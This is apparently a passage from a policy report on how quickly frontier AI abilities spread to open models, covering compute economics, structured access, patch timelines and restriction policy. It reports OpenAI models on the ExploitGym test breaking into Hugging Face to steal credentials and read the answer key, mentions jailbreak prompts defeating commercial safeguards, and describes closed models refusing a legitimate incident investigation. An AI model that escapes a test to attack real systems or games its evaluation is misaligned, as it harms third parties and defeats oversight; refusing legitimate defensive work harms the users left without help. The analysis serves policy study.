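Access to a strong base model seems to affect the lag most. Imitators who had one needed days if the method was public and a few months if it wasn't. Those who didn't have one waited at least six months, even when the method was published. Six examples can't prove this, and the projects differ greatly in size. TinyZero learned to play a number game, while R1 was a full competitor to o1.

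Shared tools sped up most of the projects but seldom prompted them. LoRA was a year and a half old when Simo Ryu applied it to Stable Diffusion, and people were running LLaMA on gaming graphics cards before llama.cpp existed.

Demand is harder to measure, although Cottier thought publicity was an important factor in the spread of GPT-3. Hobbyists mostly ignored Stable Diffusion 2, which is good evidence that free weights aren't enough for hobbyists to adopt a model.

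Hosting sites probably have more effect on how many people use a technique than on how soon it gets out. LLaMA spread by torrent while Meta was having copies removed from Hugging Face. But when Civitai deleted its models of real people, only about a tenth are known to have reappeared on Hugging Face.

### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

Training a model to a given level gets cheaper every year, so small developers might be expected to catch up eventually. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why they may not. They combine cheaper chips and better algorithms into one quantity, compute efficiency, which relates spending on training to the performance of the finished model. When it improves, two things happen at once:

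- The access effect: a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- The performance effect: a given budget buys better performance. This applies to the largest budgets too.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more computing each year. Multiplied together, these rates make training a model of a given ability about nine times cheaper each year.

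Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on each model, a smaller company $1 million and a hobbyist $10,000. If the laboratory trains a model with a new ability today, the company will be able to match it in about two years and the hobbyist in about four. The laboratory will have kept improving its own models in the meantime.

In reality, the leaders also raise their budgets. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year. Combined with the ninefold efficiency gain, that is equivalent to about a thirtyfold increase in computing each year. A developer who starts level with the leader but keeps its budget fixed would need 18 or 19 months to reach what the leader had after 12, and 37 months to reach what the leader had after 24, so the lag would grow by more than six months every year.

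The measured lag of open models hasn't grown like that. Their developers must have raised their budgets or found cheaper ways to catch up, such as distillation. The sixfold figure also comes from frontier models, and imitators who can learn from a finished model may improve faster.

Pilz and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better efficiency, and that people can use only models they have trained themselves. They acknowledge that the leaders' growing budgets and private discoveries widen the gap. Open weights matter even more for hobbyists, because a release gives them the model's abilities immediately. Hobbyists got LLaMA, Stable Diffusion and R1 through such releases, long before they could have afforded to train anything comparable.

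### Prices in 2025 and 2026

Renting chips became more expensive in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that a one-year contract for an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, found that the rental company Runpod later raised its H100 price from $3.29 to $3.99 between August and October 2026.

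*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks rental prices for three groups of chips, sorted by age. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest group and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for the oldest. The newest group's median rose partly because chips that were not yet on sale in October 2024, such as the RTX 5090, later joined the group.

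Higher chip rental prices slow the access effect but don't reverse it. If an ability needs a sixth of the computing after a year and each chip-hour costs 38% more, the total cost still falls by about 77%. The increase hardly matters to someone who only fine-tunes a model. The seven chip-hours used to fine-tune s1 would have cost $12 at the October price and $16 in March.

Availability was a bigger problem for mid-sized projects. SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or similar chips, and half of the providers it asked had sold out completely. AI laboratories were renewing their contracts instead of returning chips to the market. The shortage makes it harder for a university or a start-up to train a new open base model, and hobbyists depend on that step.

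The cost of using models fits the argument by Pilz and colleagues well. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a fixed test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the price of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond in November 2025, open models offered the best value at low and middle prices, and closed models held most of the top scores.

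Other estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely. Epoch AI found declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is lower partly because they priced whole tests, which counts the extra tokens that reasoning models write. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, documents a roughly 600-fold fall in the price per token between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced models. All of these estimates show last year's abilities getting cheaper quickly, so the differences between them don't affect the argument much.

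### Abilities with a ceiling

A leader's advantage shrinks if better performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues cite handwritten digit recognition, where software passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue more broadly in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that diminishing returns will bring low-budget models close to the best ones.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, from the same research group, show that the answer depends on the measure. Let P(C) be a model's performance when its developer has effective computing C, which counts better algorithms as extra computing. The leader's C grows by a factor b each year and the small developer's by a smaller factor a. The small developer eventually catches up if

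P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0

as the number of years t increases. Here C₀ is the computing both start with. This is always true of a measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers. If a measure has no maximum, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log(log C), which is extremely slow.

The same two models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much computing. Suppose two developers both start with 20% errors, and their computing grows 30-fold and 9-fold a year:

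| | Leader's errors | Small developer's errors | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 years | 7.0% | 10.2% | 3.2 points | 1.4 |
| After 10 years | 0.106% | 0.68% | 0.6 points | 6.4 |

The scores end up almost equal, but the small developer's model makes more than six times as many mistakes. That matters in long tasks, where one mistake can ruin everything. If every step must succeed and a model makes an error at each step with probability ε, the number of steps it can complete with probability q is about

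n = −ln(q) / ε

At even odds, the leader's model can complete about 650 steps after ten years and the small developer's about 100.

This may help explain some of the differences between cases. A person who wants one convincing fake photograph only needs a model that is good enough, and Stable Diffusion 1 has remained good enough for many abusers even though closed models are much better. Breaking into a company network takes many steps, and GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind on AISI's simulated network, compared with four months on short tasks. Attackers also face improving defenders. Fogelson and colleagues point out that their method doesn't cover contests where only the best competitor wins. In such contests, a small developer could come very close to the leader and still lose every time.

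Their result concerns the long run. In the example, the gap in errors grows for more than two years before it starts to shrink.

### What the famous cases leave out

People know about these cases because the techniques spread, often fast enough to make the news. The cases therefore can't show how often a technique doesn't spread, and they probably make diffusion look faster than it usually is.

Some abilities have spread slowly or only in part:

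- Training from scratch. Hobbyists adapt frontier-class models but don't train them. In May 2026, about 16 months after it began rebuilding R1, Hugging Face had still finished only one step of three.
- Factual knowledge. R1 matched o1 in mathematics but was far behind on short factual questions.
- Video. Open video models followed Sora by 10 and 13 months, and nobody has established that they matched it.
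- Attacks on well-protected software. GLM-5.3 produced attacks on Firefox but failed against Chrome.

Other abilities spread among companies without reaching the public. More than five groups had copied GPT-2 by August 2019, and developers finished at least nine models of GPT-3's class before anyone widely shared the weights of one. Looking only at downloads would therefore have made these models seem much harder to copy than they were.

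Outsiders can't date an ability that a laboratory never announces, and even an announced ability may be older than it seems. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020 but didn't publish the paper until December 2021. Many of the lags in the table would be longer if they started when the first laboratory had the ability.

Some dangerous abilities don't need a huge budget. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. They warn that specialised models like it could help someone develop biological weapons. For such a model, the expensive first step that slowed most of these cases would hardly exist.

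## What the lags mean for restricted access and safety windows

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts, but this protects the public only until someone releases an equivalent model. For abilities that needed a large new model, an equivalent took between four and 26 months to appear. The value of restricting access therefore depends on what other people can do in the meantime. A teenager can do almost nothing about classmates who will soon be able to make fake nude pictures of her, while a software company can repair many flaws in four months.

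### The case for structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the fact that a trained model is both information, stored in a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that does useful work. A developer that offers the model through an online service lets people use the tool without giving them the file.

He thinks this works better than publishing some details and withholding others. When a technology has both good and bad uses, people who know enough for the good ones usually know enough for the bad ones too. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that its developers at Microsoft published without the last piece of code it needed to write, because they worried about its offensive replies. Some users couldn't run it, while others found substitute code online and got the chatbot working. Developers also can't take back information they have released, or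 stop the first recipients from sharing it.

Structured access needs two kinds of control:

- Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. OpenAI let GPT-3's customers extract keywords from a text, banned spam, and judged social media posts case by case.
- Controls on modification and reproduction stop customers from altering the model or training a copy to escape the use controls. A limit on the number of requests, for instance, makes distillation harder.

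By this definition, the staged release of GPT-2 wasn't structured access. OpenAI held back the larger versions for a time, but had no control over what people did with the smaller ones.

One objection to structured access is that it gives a few companies a lot of power. Shevlane answers that governments can regulate who gets access, and that handing out copies doesn't spread power as evenly as people assume. Police would still make the arrests even if everyone could buy handcuffs, and an employee can't use a workplace surveillance system on the boss. The second argument is good for surveillance but weaker for software security, where a volunteer who maintains a program can use a model that finds flaws to protect it.

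More importantly, these controls apply only to the developer's own model. They can stop a customer from copying it, but not a rival from training another.

### Restriction as a way to buy time

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that restriction will work less well as training gets cheaper. A rule about a fixed level of ability would apply to smaller and smaller developers, and perhaps one day to private individuals. They think such a rule would be impractical for governments and also undesirable. They want society to prepare for models that it can't keep from spreading, much as countries build flood defences as well as cutting emissions.

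They divide the preparations into three kinds. For a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, these would be:

- Avoidance, which makes the attempt harder or riskier. The company can hide its employees' contact details, and the state can punish offenders.
- Defence, which makes the attempt fail. Staff can learn to recognise such emails, and the company can require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files.
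- Remedy, which limits the damage when the attempt succeeds. The company can plant false documents among the real ones. A hospital can keep backup power in case an attack cuts off the electricity.

Bernardi and colleagues don't claim that any particular measure works well. They also recommend staged release, because it gives people more time to prepare.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time lag between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare.

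Her argument depends on what a policy is trying to restrict. A government can watch the most advanced systems by concentrating on a few enormous computing clusters. But keeping terrorists from getting help with a known virus means restricting a fixed level of ability, which gets cheaper to reach every year. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were somewhat enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

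Toner doesn't oppose all restriction, and she sees value in the present practice, in which open equivalents arrive months or years after the closed originals. She also suggests lengthening this buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, so that defenders can start preparing before the first model with them appears. She concedes that this approach may fail if AI advances very fast or several new threats arrive together, and she doesn't expect it to deal with AI systems that escape human control.

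Shevlane and Toner therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both would offer the newest dangerous abilities only through a service for a while. Toner adds that the delay does little good unless somebody makes use of that time.

### How much time is left after repairs

Suppose a developer announces a model that finds and exploits software flaws, and gives it only to vetted defenders. Call this day 0. AISI describes the lag before an open equivalent as a preparation window, and its estimate of four to seven months puts the end of that window at about day 120 or day 210. For any one flaw, the time to spare is

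time left = L − (f + w + i)

where L is the day the open equivalent arrives, f is the day a defender finds the flaw, w is the number of days it takes to write a fix, and i is the number of days it takes to install it. If the result is negative, attackers get the model while computers still have the flaw.

Figures from 2026 give a rough idea of w and i. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on its programme for defenders, says that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks on average to fix. Installing the fixes takes longer. CyberScoop reports that Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations in 2025 and found a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before.

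Some programs update much faster. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) looked at 18 Firefox fixes. The median wait between publishing a fix and releasing the repaired browser was 19 days. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates companies' computers, forces a restart on day 11. The first row of the table adds these two figures. The days on which defenders find the flaw are assumptions.

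| Situation | Find (f) | Fix (w) | Install (i) | Safe on day | Left if L = 120 | Left if L = 210 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser with automatic updates | 30 | 14 | 30 | 74 | 46 | 136 |
| Typical organisation | 30 | 14 | 43 | 87 | 33 | 123 |
| Typical organisation, flaw found late | 90 | 14 | 43 | 147 | −27 | 63 |
| Maintainer needs 90 days to write the fix | 30 | 90 | 43 | 163 | −43 | 47 |
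| Flaw found late and fixed slowly | 90 | 90 | 43 | 223 | −103 | −13 |

The 90 days in the last two rows is the time the software industry usually allows before a finder makes a flaw public. If a fix takes two weeks to develop and 43 days to install, defenders need 57 days after they find a flaw, so they must find it by day 63 if the lag is four months, or by day 153 if it is seven.

These results are probably too optimistic. Anthropic's two-week average covers only flaws that have been fixed, and most of those it had reported had not yet been. The 43 days is a median, so half the cases took longer. Verizon also found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as already under attack, which ought to be the most urgent, down from 38% a year earlier. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* points out that the data come from before the recent surge in AI-discovered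 flaws, so the backlog may have grown since.

Fixing software flaws also prevents only some breaches. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches. Flaws were the most common entry point for the first time in 19 years, but most breaches still began in other ways, such as with stolen passwords.

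#### Finding was fast and fixing was slow

Anthropic's programme is a real test of this arithmetic. By 22 May, some six weeks after the announcement, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible flaws. It rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. The numbers then fell at every step:

| Step, for flaws rated high or critical | Number |
|---|---|
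| Rated so by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Still rated high or critical after the check | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers (including some unchecked) | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Anthropic gives several reasons why the last figure is low. The 90-day period had barely begun, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic also admits that it was adding work to an overloaded system and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

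The security writer Bruce Schneier was less patient in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He wrote that almost none of the flaws had a fix, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. He also denied that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. His denial fits the CyberGym results, where open and closed models score about the same, but not the tests of exploit writing, where Mythos Preview was far ahead of most others.

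Even with more time, few flaws were fixed. Five months into the programme, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings across 113 projects in Anthropic's public ledger, which listed even more withdrawn or duplicate findings. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported a VulnCheck count of 217 fixed, with 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Anthropic expected its first scan alone to yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. At about 40 fixes a month, repairing those would take eight years. The ledger omits unannounced fixes, so the true pace is faster, but it would have to be many times faster than 40 a month to finish within any lag measured so far.

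Companies that own their code did far better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers used the generally available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own software in three weeks. These customers could change the code themselves, whereas an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer. The lag was long enough for well-staffed companies but much too short for the volunteers who maintain much of the software those companies depend on.

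#### Every later patch starts a new race

A positive result in the table applies only to flaws that defenders find before the open model is released. After that, attackers can use the model to turn each new fix into an attack on people who haven't installed that fix.

Exploiting a published flaw used to take weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 published flaws. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic found that Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Its eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in computing, or about $2,000 each.

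GLM-5.3 needed between 12 and 48 hours to do something similar with Firefox updates. If an attacker needs two days and a typical organisation takes 43 to patch, the organisation is exposed for 41 days. Even with Windows Autopatch, which takes a week to offer a patch to 90% of computers, many machines are exposed for five days. Real attacks take longer than these tests because the attacker must also choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But a longer lag before the open model's release would not shorten this exposure.

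So defenders should spend some of the window making lasting changes as well as finding flaws. Mozilla, for example, has moved from monthly to roughly weekly updates. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical software in programming languages that prevent common memory errors. Some machines will still be exposed, since medical devices and factory controls often can't be updated outside fixed maintenance periods.

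### Deepfakes and biology

Software is the easiest of the three main examples to defend, because defenders can use the same dangerous ability to remove the weakness. An image generator doesn't help anyone prepare for sexual deepfakes. Kamachee and colleagues note that a school yearbook picture or a few family photos are enough to make one, so even someone who deletes every social media account can still be targeted.

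Most of the useful preparation is therefore up to governments, schools and websites, and they took much longer than the lag allowed. Stable Diffusion followed DALL-E 2 by four months, and the EU's ban on "nudification" apps began to apply more than four years later. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, a victim has almost no defence in advance, which leaves avoidance, such as prosecuting offenders and cutting off their payments, and remedy, such as removing the pictures quickly. A longer lag would have improved preparation only if somebody had passed those laws in the meantime, but even without preparation it would have spared people the abuse that happened during those extra months.

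In biology, the time needed may be longer than any lag so far. Toner lists several measures, which she offers as a sketch because she isn't a biosecurity expert:

- checks on orders for synthetic DNA
- stockpiles of protective equipment
- better monitoring for outbreaks
- medicines that work against many viruses at once

She doesn't estimate how long they would take. As a rough guide, regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was a record, and nobody can start on a vaccine against a virus that an attacker hasn't made yet. Masks and DNA checks are more realistic within months.

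The DNA checks also have the advantage of still working after the model has spread, because someone who gets instructions from a downloaded model still has to obtain the material. Shevlane cites laboratories that print DNA to order as an early example of structured access, since they can screen each request and refuse dangerous ones.

By Toner's reckoning, the time to prepare for biological threats has already begun. In early 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The Next Web reports that the safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 in 2026 and found that it was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks and refused none of the risky ones. CAISI's assessment, published by the American standards agency NIST, likewise found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American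 models did. None of this shows that GLM-5.2 could guide a novice through making a weapon. But if an open model becomes able to do so, its safeguards probably won't add much time to prepare.

### Ways to gain more time

#### Vetted access

Vetted access gives defenders a head start, and the developer can revoke it if something goes wrong. The best evidence that vetted access works comes from Firefox. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of writing exploits. Anthropic argued in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards good enough for an unrestricted release.

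Restricted access mainly disadvantages the people the developer doesn't choose. Project Glasswing had about 50 partners in its first weeks, but far more organisations write important software. Ordinary closed services aren't secure either. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that reliably defeat the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria plan attacks with AI, mostly using closed models. But a company that learns of such a prompt or customer can respond.

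#### Delayed weights

Delaying a model's release adds to L and still lets everyone have the model eventually. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for 11 to 14 days, which is long enough for Windows Autopatch to install a finished patch but far short of the 57 days a typical organisation needs after someone finds a flaw. A 60-day delay would change the −27 and −43 in the table to 33 and 17. With an original lag of four months, though, the flaw that people found late and fixed slowly would still be 43 days behind.

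Kamachee and colleagues suggest using the delay to learn about misuse. A developer could first let people send requests to the model, then let them fine-tune it through the developer's own service, then release some of its layers, and finally release all of the weights. At each step, the developer could add safeguards before going on. But a competitor can end any delay by releasing a similar model. Several Chinese companies now compete to have the best open model, so a developer acting alone can't count on gaining 60 days.

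#### Filtering and safeguards that resist tampering

Filtering the training data keeps a model from learning an ability. Users can teach it that ability later, but they need examples, computing power and some skill. Filtering made Stable Diffusion 2 much less useful for abuse, but people could go back to the first version.

Filtering should work best when the dangerous material is separate from what most people need. A general-purpose model can do without many details about making viruses more dangerous, but Bernardi and colleagues warn that removing virology would hold back students and scientists who fight disease. Developers would find it harder to decide what to remove for hacking, because finding a security flaw takes much the same knowledge as writing and repairing good code.

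Tamper-resistant safeguards are designed to make a model hard to retrain. Shevlane describes an early method, MimosaNet, that adds weights to a finished model. These weights don't affect the model's answers, but changing them ruins its performance. Another early method makes the model work properly only with a secret key. But Shevlane calls protecting software on a user's own computer "an uphill struggle".

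The best recent result is the image model that resisted 2,500 steps of retraining on explicit pictures. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that people can partly undo most current methods with clever prompts or a little retraining. If researchers find a method that lasts, it would be more valuable than a delay because it would keep protecting people after the release.

#### Controls on hosting sites

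Hosting sites could do much more to make harmful models harder to find. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words such as "teen" and "petite" and found more than 26,000 models. A word in a model's name doesn't prove what the model is for, but sites could start by checking these models.

This kind of obstacle works much better against some dangers than others. Many people make sexual deepfakes, including teenagers, and each one who gives up means fewer victims. A few determined people can do enormous damage with hacking or biological weapons, and they will find a copy of the model somewhere. Removing GLM-5.3 from Hugging Face would inconvenience thousands of harmless users but probably wouldn't hinder any competent criminal gang.

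Shevlane proposes a larger role for such sites, in which a central organisation would run models for many small developers and decide who may use each one. A university laboratory then wouldn't have to choose between publishing its model's weights and building its own secure service.

### Open release as a defence: the Hugging Face break-in

The opposing view is that defenders need powerful models they can run themselves. Cohen argued something similar about GPT-2 in 2019. A much better example for this argument came in July 2026, when an AI system broke into Hugging Face.

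Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder uploaded a dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software the company uses to process datasets. It could then run commands on one of the company's servers. From there it collected passwords and other credentials and spread to several groups of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face's own AI-based monitoring flagged the unusual activity.

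At the time, Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible, but it turned out to be OpenAI's. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the models were taking the ExploitGym test and broke into Hugging Face to read the test's answer key. They needed hours for work that would take a skilled person weeks.

To find out what had happened, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. Its staff first tried Claude Opus and Fable, but the logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own hardware and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

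Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. It adds that this isn't an argument against safeguards on closed models. The advice also applies to smaller companies. One reader replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four Nvidia Sparks, which are small desktop computers, although most small firms don't own even one.

The break-in is good evidence that safeguards can fail defenders when they most need help, but weaker evidence that everyone needs the weights. Anthropic had already started a programme that lifts some safeguards for verified security professionals, and an organisation that joined in advance might have avoided the problem. But even a verified customer would have had to send the stolen credentials to another company. A developer could instead give its weights to selected defenders, but Meta tried something like that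 with LLaMA, and the weights leaked within about a week.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that attackers move faster than defenders and that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". When SaferAI tested the models' safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't complete the test. Nine days after GLM-5.2's release, Axios reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its limits.

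The patching figures mostly support Papadatos, since a typical organisation takes six weeks to fully patch a flaw. Delangue is right that one good defence can protect millions of people, but mainly when the defender writes the software, as Mozilla does. A hospital that only installs other people's updates gains much less from GLM-5.2, and it faces attackers who also have the model.

### What American policy covers

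American policy has so far concentrated on closed models. In the summer of 2026, the White House had a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain frontier models, but The Next Web reported that it didn't yet cover open ones, which nobody can withdraw after release. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six American companies had agreed to hire outside auditors under a later voluntary accord. Neither Z.ai nor Moonshot is among them.

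The administration has sent mixed signals about going further. After the Hugging Face break-in, White House adviser David Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models don't refuse. But in August, Axios wrote that the administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models.

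Sacks has a point about abilities that open models already have, because refusing those requests mostly affects honest customers. His argument doesn't apply to abilities that open models still lack, such as the exploit-writing skill that separates Mythos 5 from GLM-5.3. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead suggests safety tests for all powerful models, open or closed, although Semafor quotes him as writing that open models "potentially present a higher risk".

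Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major federal proposals, none of which was law on 4 December. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced one. It isn't yet clear how any of them would work for open weights. Approval in advance would suit open models better than a power to act later, since a regulator can't recall copies. But a developer in Beijing could publish its weights without US approval, and American regulators would then have to rely on whatever control they have over the companies that host the files or rent out the computers to run them.
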